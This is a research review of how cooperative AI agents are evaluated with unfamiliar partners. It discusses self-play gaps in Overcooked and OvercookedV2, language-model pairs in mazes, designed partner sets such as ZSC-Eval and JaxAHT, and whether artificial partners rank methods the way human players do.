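They isolated the last cause with a toy problem called the Button Game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. This lights one of $2N$ bulbs, and the animal determines whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and -10 if he is wrong. Whichever button Alice presses, the bulb reveals the animal, so she and Bob have nothing to agree on.

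Gessler and colleagues used self-play to train ten pairs of agents on a game in which Alice presses buttons that light bulbs and Bob guesses from the bulbs he sees. Each pair played perfectly together, but the Bobs failed when paired with new Alices. A trained Alice presses only certain buttons, so her Bob never learns what the other bulbs mean. They then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw every bulb and guessed correctly with all the Alices. The ten original pairs score much lower in cross-play than in self-play, even though the game has no coordination problem.

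*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* uses a version of an older game with the same animals. Alice can signal the animal to Bob by switching a light on or off, give up 3 points to reveal it, or take 1 point and quit. Nothing ties "on" to either animal, so pairs trained together settle on an arbitrary code and earn 10 points, but partners with opposite codes lose 10. Seeing more situations wouldn't help Bob here. The safe choice for strangers is to reveal the animal and earn 7.

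Which of the two games does Overcooked resemble? Gessler and colleagues tested this by giving agents more situations without giving them new partners:

1. Have all ten agents play together in every pairing and save every tenth state of the kitchen.
2. Train each agent in self-play as usual, but start every episode from one of the saved states.
3. Repeat the cycle ten times during training, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary agents.

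No agent ever trains with another, so they cannot negotiate a shared convention. The scores are averages over 500 episodes:

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
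| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Two layouts had no real gap to begin with. In the other three, cross-play scores rose a lot, and no pairing in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from unfamiliar states.

This is also relevant to why varied partners helped in the first Overcooked studies. Encountering more situations evidently helps a lot by itself, at least when the test partners are other trained agents.

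The conclusion is a bit too strong for two of the layouts. Agents with varied starts still lose about a quarter of their self-play score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit when they change partners. Some of the cross-play improvement may also come from better cooking, since self-play scores rose too. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, so each agent had practised from positions its future partners had created. Designers working separately could not arrange this, and a wide but unrelated set of starting positions might have helped less.

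The size of the gap also depends on how the agents are trained. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used ordinary self-play training on the original kitchens and found a 66-point gap in Cramped Room (253 against 187), where Gessler and colleagues had found a 2-point gap. In Counter Circuit, the same agents' scores fell from 158 to 32. The study's Fictitious Co-Play agents had almost no gap in Counter Circuit, but only because they scored around 105 with any partner, including themselves.

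In Hanabi, cross-play scores can depend heavily on the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased two-player cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* explains the effect with a proof that, in an idealised setting, enough randomness in training leads every run to the same policy, which does not depend on arbitrary labels.

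Much of the well-known gap in standard self-play came from a coefficient that researchers had set too low. Raising it does not work everywhere. In Yokai, the gap closes only when the coefficient is so high that agents can no longer learn to play. In Hanabi, raising it produces agreement among siblings, but that agreement did not carry over to the AH2AC2 proxies.

### A kitchen that requires communication

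Gessler and colleagues judge the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither has information the other lacks. Most layouts have few good strategies, which leaves little room for conflicting conventions. If agents fail in Overcooked mainly because they encounter unfamiliar states, a method could rank first by handling those states better and still be unable to settle on conventions with a new partner.

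Their replacement, OvercookedV2, restricts what each player can see, adds several ingredients and recipes, and can start players in random places. The current recipe appears on an indicator that may be visible to only one player. They designed three kinds of layout around this:

- **Grounded coordination.** One player sees the recipe and the other has to cook it. The first can invent a signal, such as placing an ingredient on a counter, or pay to press a button that displays the recipe to both.
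- **Test-time protocol formation.** There is no button, but both players learn whether a delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to build a code as they play.
- **Demo cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback. The player who knows the recipe has to show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives cross-play scores on the six layouts, with ordinary self-play first for comparison. Scores can be negative because the team loses points for wrong deliveries. The last column is from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*.

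| Layout | Self-play agents with themselves | Self-play agents | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 196 |
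| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 203 |

Training from varied starting states worked very well in the original Overcooked kitchens but helps substantially in only one of the OvercookedV2 kitchens. This is good evidence that OvercookedV2 tests something the original did not. Self-play agents had learned private signals, and with new partners they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup.

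The original layouts are still worth keeping because they are a fair test of whether an agent can cope with a partner who does ordinary things differently, though they are a poor test of whether two agents can agree on a code. A person who shares a kitchen with an agent will constantly put it in states it has not seen. If it then freezes in a corner, it is a bad partner, and the person will hardly care whether the cause was a clash of conventions or poor generalisation.

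OvercookedV2 is also a set of puzzles designed to make private signals fail, and Gessler and colleagues published no games with people on it. Their results don't show whether an agent that does well on the test-time layouts would work well with people. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge that no single benchmark covers the whole problem and that their Fictitious Co-Play agents might have done better with a larger pool of partners.

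Researchers had expected progress on these layouts to need fundamentally new methods. Less than two years later, most of that progress had come from general-purpose language models. Programs written by models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat all the earlier methods in cross-play on all six layouts. The same happened in Yokai. With nine cards and perfect memory, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 when paired with one another, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. In a harder version where players can forget cards, programs written by Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9, compared with a reference score of 5.7 for pairs of people, based on 25 games.

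Memorised solutions don't seem to explain this compatibility, since GPT-6 Astra got none right when asked to name the six OvercookedV2 layouts. But the same fixed network wrote all of a given model's programs and probably brought the same default ideas to each. The study reports that programs by different developers' models are compatible too, which is better evidence. Even those models have probably learned from much of the same public text, so they could share defaults that a person or a differently built agent would not.

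### Language models from different developers

Companies already connect language-model agents that other companies built, so these agents ordinarily work with independently trained partners. Unlike players in Hanabi and Overcooked, they can also talk to each other.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each get a map of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps show every square. The agents exchange messages for up to 50 turns in total and must agree on each move before making it. They get no instructions on how to describe a square. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the team ends $b$ steps from the goal, it scores $(a-b)/a$, which is 1 for a solved maze and negative if the team finishes farther from the goal than it started.

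This design separates skill at mazes from skill at working together, because one model can also attempt the maze alone. Half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when working alone with the map split into two halves. Virtually all did worse when two copies of the same model each got one half.

Two copies of a Hanabi agent score close to an upper limit in self-play because they have practised a code together. Copies of a language model have no agreed way to describe this particular maze, so even self-play tests their coordination. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row. The mistake was not obvious at first because the start and the goal had the same coordinates either way.

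A mixed pair usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, even though the stronger model could veto bad moves. A mixed pair could also score lower than the weaker model did with its own copy, as happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was paired with GPT-4.1 mini. Some models worked better within their own family. Flash-Lite gained nothing from pairing with the stronger GPT-4.1 but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents were the same model.

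Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, o3 began by setting a coordinate system, stating its position and asking about the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant, and when it went first, o3 partly copied its looser style.

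In a follow-up experiment, o3 wrote only the opening message before a weaker model replaced it. That message alone substantially raised the weaker model's results. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer they had already been talking.

A cross-play matrix should therefore list the two orders separately. Averaging over seats, as is usual, would give this pair about 0.70 and hide a difference of 0.15 between them, which a developer could exploit by choosing which agent speaks first.

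The 32 models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones, so their scores are of little use now. Davidson and colleagues also say mazes can't represent every kind of collaboration. Their prompt told the agents they were being timed and should hurry, which may have discouraged careful openings.

Other work finds that mixed teams of language models lose some points at Hanabi, but far fewer than mixed pairs of agents trained by self-play. In what they call preliminary evidence, Ramesh and colleagues put one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 in teams of its own kind, among copies of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those two averages, whereas SAD fell from 24 points to 2.5. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that language models rely more on the literal meaning of hints and have had no chance to develop a private code.

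In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of three took the roles of warrior, forager and miner. The study compared each of six mixed teams with the average score its models achieved in single-model teams. All six did worse on the tasks that required coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. They did better on the basic tasks, by 1.1 points. Swapping the roles among the same three models changed the results, so a mixed team's score, like a pair's, depends on which agent takes which role.

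The number of combinations is a practical obstacle. Testing all 32 maze models with each other, in both orders, would take 1,024 pairings and more than 50,000 conversations at Davidson and colleagues' minimum of 50 per pairing. They instead tested selected pairs from five providers, so any average over those pairs depends on which pairs they chose. Each new model also adds another row and column to the matrix of pairings.

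## The case for scoring against a designed set of held-out agents

A fixed set of partners avoids a matrix of pairings that grows with every new agent. If the set has 30 partners, testing a new agent takes 30 pairings, however many agents other researchers have tested. Researchers can also compare scores across papers that use the same set.

Advocates of this approach want evaluators to start from how people will use the agent, specify the behaviours it may meet, build partners that show those behaviours, and then leave the set unchanged. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good test needs partners from outside the training algorithm's own pool, because the algorithm determines which partners an agent learns with, while the application determines which ones it meets.

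Wang and colleagues object to three kinds of test partner: human players are costly, Overcooked proxies play in a narrow range of ways, and self-play agents from new random seeds resemble the agents that many methods already train with. They found that populations trained with MEP behaved alike even when the seeds, settings and network designs differed.

Testing finished agents against one another can inflate an agent's score, because some of its test partners may come from its own training pool. Removing those partners would make the comparison unfair, because each method would then face a different set. A separate set of partners that no agent trained with avoids both problems.

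### Partners with preferences

Wang and colleagues make their partners by giving each one a liking or dislike for certain events in the game. The partner learns from the reward

$$r_w(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\phi(s_t,a_t)^{\top}w,$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward, $\phi$ records which events occurred at that step, and $w$ gives each event a weight. In Overcooked the events include taking an onion from the dispenser, putting an ingredient in a pot, delivering a soup and standing still. Most of the weights lie between −20 and 10, and at most three can differ from zero, which rules out very strange partners. Keeping $r$ in the sum discourages sabotage.

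For example, a weight of −20 on delivering a soup cancels the 20 points that the soup earns. A partner with this weight gains nothing by delivering a soup itself, but still earns 20 points when its teammate delivers one. It has a reason to help with the cooking and leave the deliveries to its teammate.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a reward function at random. Train a partner on it alongside a second agent that receives only the game's reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the first.
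2. Repeat this to produce up to 194 candidates, and discard any that cannot deliver a single soup with their best response.
3. Select a subset of partners whose best responses differ.
4. Add a weaker version of each selected partner, saved at the point in training when it earned about half its final return with the best response.
5. Train best responses to the partners in the final set, for use in normalising scores.

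The result is a set of 20 or 30 partners per kitchen, and each ego agent plays 50 episodes with every one of them.

The first step may also produce conventions the designer did not intend. The partner and its best response learn together, so they can settle on arbitrary conventions, as a self-play pair can. Even if an ego agent infers that it should do the serving for a partner designed to avoid serving, it may then score badly because it never learned the pair's conventions.

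### Different partners, same response

The third step matters because partners can look different without testing different skills. Imagine three partners in a kitchen where either player can make soup alone. The first paces up and down in an out-of-the-way corner, the second stands still there, and the third keeps filling the pots but never serves. The first two move differently, but the ego agent should respond to both in the same way, by doing all the work itself. With the third, it should fetch dishes and serve the soup.

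Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses instead of the partners. They count how often each event occurs in the play of best response $i$ and put the counts in a vector $\theta_i$. For a set $S$ of partners, the best-response diversity is the determinant of a similarity matrix:

$$\text{BR-Div}(S)=\det(K_S),\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j.$$

Suppose the best responses to the two idle partners each put 9 onions in pots and deliver 3 soups, giving the vector (9, 3). The best response to the pot-filler delivers 6 soups and handles no onions, giving (0, 6). The determinants for two possible pairs of partners are

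$$\det\begin{pmatrix}90&90\\90&90\end{pmatrix}=0,\qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}90&18\\18&36\end{pmatrix}=2916.$$

The pair of idle partners has a determinant of zero, so a selector that maximises the determinant would keep one of them and add the pot-filler. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span, so it is zero when one vector is a linear combination of the others.

The 194 candidates form far too many subsets to check them all. Wang and colleagues instead draw many subsets using a determinantal point process, which samples each subset with a probability proportional to its determinant, and keep the best one.

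The measure has some weaknesses. The determinant is always zero when a set has more partners than there are kinds of event, so a short event list limits how many partners the measure can handle. The formula also uses raw counts, which gives frequent events such as moving more influence than rare ones such as delivering. Wang and colleagues show that their partners vary more in these counts than proxies or self-play agents do, but some of that extra variety was bound to appear because they used the same events to create and select the partners.

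Wang and colleagues found a weakness that a single average would miss when they split the partners into a stronger and a weaker half by how well each played with itself. Existing methods fell further short of the best response with the stronger half, and larger training pools helped less there. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pools contain too few distinct experts. Fictitious Co-Play owes much of its success to training with half-trained and untrained partners, so a method can learn to compensate for a weak teammate without learning to coordinate with a skilled one.

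The choice of game still limits how well a set of partners can distinguish between methods. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, all the methods did about equally well, and even self-play agents did well. Wang and colleagues got larger differences by adding kitchens that need more frequent exchanges and by adding recipes. They also tested the methods on a football exercise with three attackers, where self-play earned 0.20 of the best response's return. The five methods that train with populations earned between 0.75 and 0.81, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the scores clearly separated self-play from these five but could not rank them.

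### A ready-made suite for three games

ZSC-Eval mainly provides a method for generating partners. *JaxAHT* supplies ready-made partners for three games and draws them from several sources so that no single method determines the whole set.

| Game | Hand-written partners | Trained partners | Partners derived from human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 12 strategies of three types | From four algorithms | A model built from 1,299 games |
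| Overcooked | Onion carrier, plate carrier and all-round cook | From four algorithms | Clones of the players recorded by Carroll and colleagues |
| Hanabi | Eight rule-based bots | From four algorithms | None (users are directed to AH2AC2) |

The four algorithms are IPPO, which here means ordinary self-play, and CoMeDi, BRDiv and LBRDiv, which are designed to produce varied partners. BRDiv trains partners together with their best responses, rewarding high scores from matched pairs and low scores from mismatched pairs. LBRDiv looks for a small set of partners that covers the same range. BRDiv is a training method, unlike the similarly named selection measure in ZSC-Eval.

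The foraging model gives the suite new human data, collected from 180 participants who played with bots. Most of these bots followed the suite's own hand-written strategies. The researchers dropped people who idled, made too many failed moves or scored zero in at least five of their eight games. The model therefore reflects how reasonably competent people play with these bots, which may differ from how they play with one another.

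*JaxAHT* checks the suite's diversity in two ways. The first is a cross-play matrix that pairs every partner with every best response. If the partners need different responses, each should score well with its own best response and worse with the others. The results generally fit this pattern, but some groups of partners, especially those of the same type, scored well with one another's best responses. Such a group adds less variety to the suite than the same number of partners that need different responses.

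The second check addresses a possible flaw in the first. Two partners might behave almost identically and still seem to need different responses, only because each best response breaks down after a small change. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to identify each pair of partner and best response from a recording of its play. When they plotted the network's internal representations, the pairs formed largely separate clusters.

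This is good evidence that the pairs behave in recognisably different ways, but weaker evidence that the differences matter, because a network trained to tell pairs apart can use any consistent quirk, including one in the best response. The two checks together are more convincing than either alone.

### Tuning without the test partners

Researchers can easily fit an agent to a fixed set of test partners, even if it never trains with them, by trying a hundred versions and keeping the one that scores best with those partners. *JaxAHT* guards against this with a validation set of partners that appear in neither training nor testing. For most combinations of method and task, *JaxAHT* tried 140 settings and kept the one with the best average on the validation set.

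The precaution is worthwhile because the settings had a large effect on scores, and an untuned method could easily lose to a weaker but well-tuned one. But the validation partners come from the same four algorithms as the trained test partners and include no hand-written or human-derived ones. The tuning therefore prepares a method better for the trained test partners than for the rest.

The benchmark covers five tasks: two sizes of foraging grid, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and a small version of Hanabi. Methods that build their own training partners all received the same amount of training on a given task, with five seeds each.

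No method came first on every task. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. ROTATE keeps creating new partners that expose the current agent's weaknesses. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well against newer methods designed to fix its shortcomings, and *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less strictly for compute.

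The best way to train an ego agent also depended on the game. LIAM and MeLIBA, two methods that learn an explicit summary of the teammate, made no real difference in foraging and did markedly worse than plain PPO in the small Hanabi game. But in Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO. The researchers attribute this to roles, since a partner that carries onions needs a very different teammate from one that carries plates.

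COLE was often the weakest method, and it did best with the IPPO partners. Its training partners all come from a process that only maximises return, so they probably resemble ordinary self-play agents. A test set of mostly self-play agents would therefore inflate its score.

The leading methods could also have benefited from test partners that were produced in the same way as their training partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains with self-play agents and CoMeDi trains with its own varied partners, and the test set includes both kinds. However, BRDiv and LBRDiv also supplied test partners, and neither was among the three strongest methods, so this similarity does not guarantee a good score.

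### Mild and severe changes of partner

Held-out partners can differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are. One might be a new run of a familiar algorithm, while another might be a program written on entirely different principles.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* varies how much test partners differ from training partners within one game, OvercookedV2. The smallest change holds out some settings of a hand-written partner. For instance, an agent can train with assembly-line cooks who fetch ingredients or switch roles, then be tested with one who handles the plates. A larger change uses one set of trained partners for training and another for testing. The main experiments make the largest change, using 80 trained partners for training and hand-written ones for testing.

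The researchers order the four families of hand-written partners by how much they can accomplish alone. The first contributes little, the second keeps to its own part of the kitchen, the third follows an assembly line, and the fourth does whatever seems most useful at the moment. To check that these partners were unfamiliar, the researchers compared the actions that different partners would take in the same situations. Trained and hand-written partners typically chose different actions more than half the time. This confirms that the hand-written partners behave differently but, as with the two idle cooks, it doesn't show that an agent must respond to them differently.

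The agents under test were sequence models, which are supposed to adapt from the record of play so far, without further training. They did moderately better with new trained partners than with hand-written ones, but they didn't improve much as they gained experience with either kind. Both tests would have counted as "held-out", so a paper could have reported only the one with trained partners and made the agents look better.

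The harder test also shows how a wide range of partners can still separate agents poorly. The table gives average returns in one of the simpler kitchens for two sequence models, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, and for an agent that acts at random:

| Partner family | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes little | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
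| Keeps to its own area | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Assembly line | 9.8 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| Most useful action | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.2 |

Scores here depend almost entirely on the partner. The fourth family can do the job so well alone that even a random teammate gets 35 points with it, and it accounts for most of each model's overall average of 12.5. Neither model scores at all with the first two families, and we cannot tell from these returns alone whether a better agent would.

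The random agent is therefore an essential comparison. It averaged 7.4 across all the familiar kitchens, against 8.1 for Algorithm Distillation and 7.4 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The study concludes that these methods fail to adapt to their partners, and their lack of improvement over time supports that. The averages are weaker evidence because the ego agent has little chance to affect the score in many of the games.

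### When the partners adapt too

Most designed partners stick to one way of playing. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, also test agents with partners that can follow some conventions but not others. In one of their games, two players each choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds. They score when their choices match, and some matches pay more than others. The three test populations are:

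- **Fixed partners**, which always choose the same action.
- **Trained adaptive partners**, each of which has learned to follow a limited selection of conventions.
- **Hand-written adaptive partners**, which start with a default action and switch only if the other player chooses one particular alternative.

The scores below are percentages of the reward range in the version of the game where every convention has a different value. Even a perfect agent would score well below 100, because many partners cannot follow the convention with the highest value.

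| Agent | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-written adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 37.4 | 24.0 | 14.9 |
| CoMeDi | 29.0 | 48.1 | 8.7 |
| MEP | 30.3 | 46.3 | 14.3 |
| ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |

Fictitious Co-Play scores higher than CoMeDi with the fixed partners and the hand-written ones, but half as much as CoMeDi with the trained adaptive ones. All three populations are new to both agents, so a reader who knows only that the partners were "held-out" cannot tell which result to expect.

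Sriraman and colleagues' method, ConventionPlay, trains an agent with both fixed and partly adaptive partners. The agent tries higher-reward conventions before settling for the partner's first choice. With a fixed partner committed to the worst convention, it spends three to six rounds trying alternatives, while most other agents adopt the partner's convention within one to three. This exploration slightly lowers its score with partners that cannot change and raises it with those that can.

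A larger failure occurs in another game, where two agents build an object by passing it back and forth and applying tools. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, each responding to the levels below. When every way of building the object earned the same reward, its five-level version scored 87.6 with fixed partners, close to the 90.0 of Fictitious Co-Play. With the two adaptive populations it fell to 8.6 and 3.5, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 82.7 and 76.9. Sriraman and colleagues explain that both players can end up waiting for the other to commit. Fixed partners always commit, so testing with them alone would not have revealed the problem.

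Sriraman and colleagues made their test stricter as the work developed. In a workshop version from April 2026, they wrote fixed test partners to match the conventions they had observed in the training population, then trained adaptive partners from those. By October, they chose the fixed partners from knowledge of the task and had added the hand-written adaptive partners. The trained adaptive partners still come from the sampling procedure that ConventionPlay uses in training, which gives it an advantage. Its lead over its rivals when paired with the hand-written partners is better evidence, although the same researchers wrote those partners too.

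### Rare situations and background populations

An average over a broad set of partners can hide a serious fault. An agent that fails completely with one partner in thirty and plays perfectly with the rest still has an average normalised return of 97%. Another agent could get the same average by scoring 97% with every partner, and most people would rather work with the second agent.

As Wang and colleagues note, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) argued that average reward in training or validation doesn't reflect an agent's robustness. Knott and colleagues proposed borrowing the unit test from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of a program. They recommended looking for unusual situations and partner behaviours, then writing a test of whether the agent responds sensibly to each.

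The plates that stalled the 2019 Overcooked agents would make a good unit test of whether an agent clears obstacles or works around them. The situation may be too rare to affect an average score, but testing it directly gives a clear result and shows what to fix. But someone has to think of the situation first, and a list of passed tests doesn't show how well the agent will do in ordinary play. Unit tests are therefore more useful alongside a partner set than in place of one.

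Fixed test populations also have a precedent outside ad hoc teamwork. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) tests agents with a "background population" of unfamiliar agents. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios, which shows that researchers can share fixed populations on a large scale. But players in many of these games have partly conflicting interests, so an agent's score may reflect how well it bargains or protects itself, in addition to how well it cooperates.

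### Does the designer choose the winner?

One objection to a designed set is that the choice of behaviours determines which method ranks first. ZSC-Eval's results lend this some support. HSP did not train with ZSC-Eval's test partners, but many of its training partners were made in almost the same way. It ranked first in 48% of the Overcooked comparisons across layouts and training-pool sizes, ahead of MEP at 30%.

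HSP may still have deserved its lead, because training with partners that have preferences could be good preparation for strangers. In the football exercise, where the test partners also preferred certain events, HSP had no clear advantage over the other population methods. With human players, it came first in one kitchen and third in another. *JaxAHT* uses partners from other sources and might have helped settle the question, but its benchmark doesn't include HSP.

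The results from *ConventionPlay* show that a designer could put either Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi ahead with a choice of partners that looks reasonable. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the partners in the matching game are trained adaptive ones and the rest are fixed. Fictitious Co-Play then averages $37.4-13.4q$ and CoMeDi averages $29.0+19.1q$, so CoMeDi scores higher once $q$ exceeds about 0.26. If the adaptive partners are hand-written instead, CoMeDi doesn't score higher at any value of $q$.

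ConventionPlay's lead over Fictitious Co-Play is more robust. It holds if at least about 3% of partners are trained adaptive agents, or at least 27% are hand-written ones. Readers can tell which rankings hold for most reasonable choices of partner if papers publish a separate score for each kind of partner.

The objection applies to other partner sets too, since even a sample of people gives more weight to some ways of playing than others. The designer of an artificial set at least has to write the choices down, so critics can dispute them or rerun the test with a different mixture. Designers can also reduce their influence by including partners that other teams built, and by checking whether a method keeps its rank when they remove the partners most like its training pool.

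The harder problem is behaviour that nobody thought to include. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events takes a thorough understanding of the task and that no list is likely to be complete. Each of their rewards also depends only on what is happening at that moment. A designer can therefore ask for a partner that dislikes carrying onions, but cannot directly ask for one that stops passing onions after its teammate has ignored three of them, even though people often behave this way.

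A published set may also lose value with use. *JaxAHT* has released its test partners and their best responses for anyone to download. This makes results easy to repeat, but it also lets developers train with the test partners, deliberately or by accident. AH2AC2 prevents this by keeping its test partners on a private server.

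## Do artificial partners rank agents as people do?

Games with people are slow to organise and hard to repeat, so developers would like an artificial partner set that gives the same answer. That could mean three different things. Write $J_A(e)$ for an ego agent's average return with the artificial set and $J_H(e)$ for its average return with people. The weakest claim is that both give the same winner, so the agent with the highest $J_A$ also has the highest $J_H$. A stronger claim is that both give the same order, so that for any two agents $e$ and $f$,

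$$J_A(e)>J_A(f)\iff J_H(e)>J_H(f).$$

The strongest is that both give the same score, with $J_A(e)=J_H(e)$ for every agent.

A developer choosing one agent to release only needs the same agent to score best with artificial partners as with people. For a leaderboard, the whole ranking must match. Predicting how many soups an agent will deliver with people requires matching scores.

### Five methods in two kitchens

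In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues directly tested whether artificial partners rank agents as people do. They recruited 152 people through a university platform and kept the data from 145. Each person played 14 games of about a minute, one with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens. The published comparison ranks five methods: plain self-play and four that train with varied partners (HSP, MEP, FCP and COLE).

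The five methods also played with three sets of artificial partners: ZSC-Eval's designed partners, which favor or avoid particular events in the kitchen; a human proxy; and a group of trained self-play agents. The table shows how each method ranked with each kind of partner. The last column gives the correlation recalculated for the four methods other than self-play.

| Layout | Partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people | Without self-play |
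|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | Designed set | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | Designed set | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
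| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The correlation is Spearman's, which compares two rankings of $n$ methods:

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first and HSP fourth with the self-play partners, but HSP ranked first and COLE fourth with people. The other three methods kept their places. The differences are therefore 3, 0, 0, 3 and 0, their squares add up to 18, and the correlation is $1-108/120=0.10$.

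COLE's success here fits its results in *JaxAHT*, where it also did best with self-play partners.

### What five ranks can prove

Five methods can finish in 120 orders. Five of those orders have a correlation of 0.90 or more with the human result: the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours. A partner set that ranked the methods at random would therefore reach 0.90 about 4% of the time, and the proxy's 0.60 17.5% of the time (21 of the 120 orders).

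Even this overstates how closely artificial partners match people's rankings, because self-play comes last with every kind of partner. Self-play agents were already known to do badly with strangers. A partner set that ranks self-play last and orders the other four methods at random has an average correlation of 0.50 with the human ranking, and its correlation is at least 0.90 one time in six.

With self-play fixed in last place, the other four methods can finish in 24 orders in each kitchen, which gives 576 combinations across the two. Only seven of these match the human results as closely as the designed set did, measured by the sum of squared differences, while 85 (15%) match them as closely as the proxy did. This calculation treats the kitchens as independent, which is not quite true because the same people played in both. It is still fair evidence that the designed set detected more than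 the weakness of self-play.

This result is much weaker evidence that the designed set is better than the proxy. The two sets gave identical rankings in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, the rankings differed only in the order of HSP and MEP, and that swap accounts for the whole difference between 1.00 and 0.60.

Ranks also hide the size of the gaps between methods. Two methods with adjacent ranks could differ by five soups or by a tenth of a soup, and in the second case their order might change with a new group of participants. Splitting the 145 people into two random halves and correlating the method rankings from each half would test how stable the human order is. If the correlation were only 0.80, there would be little reason to expect a set of artificial partners to match the human ranking much more closely.

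Separate human studies can rank the same methods differently. When Biswas and colleagues tested four of these methods with people in Counter Circuit, the ranking was COLE, MEP, HSP, FCP. In ZSC-Eval it was HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.80, as low as the correlation between people and the self-play partners. The disagreement may come from differences in the agents rather than in how students in Arizona and participants in China play. ZSC-Eval's version of COLE ranks its training partners by a simpler rule than the original, to save computing time, and the other agents may have differed too. A set of artificial partners can therefore be validated only with the same agents that people played with.

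### The same agents with a proxy and with people

HSP's original study, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, published both scores and ranks for four methods. TrajDiv, the only one not yet mentioned, trains with a pool of partners that produce varied sequences of play. Each kitchen had twelve participants, who first explored the agents freely and then played 24 games, six with each agent, aiming for the highest score they could get. The table averages scores across the two starting positions.

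| Layout | Partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Human proxy | 243 | 248 | 242 | 259 |
| | People | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 161 | 163 | 146 | 160 |
| | People | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
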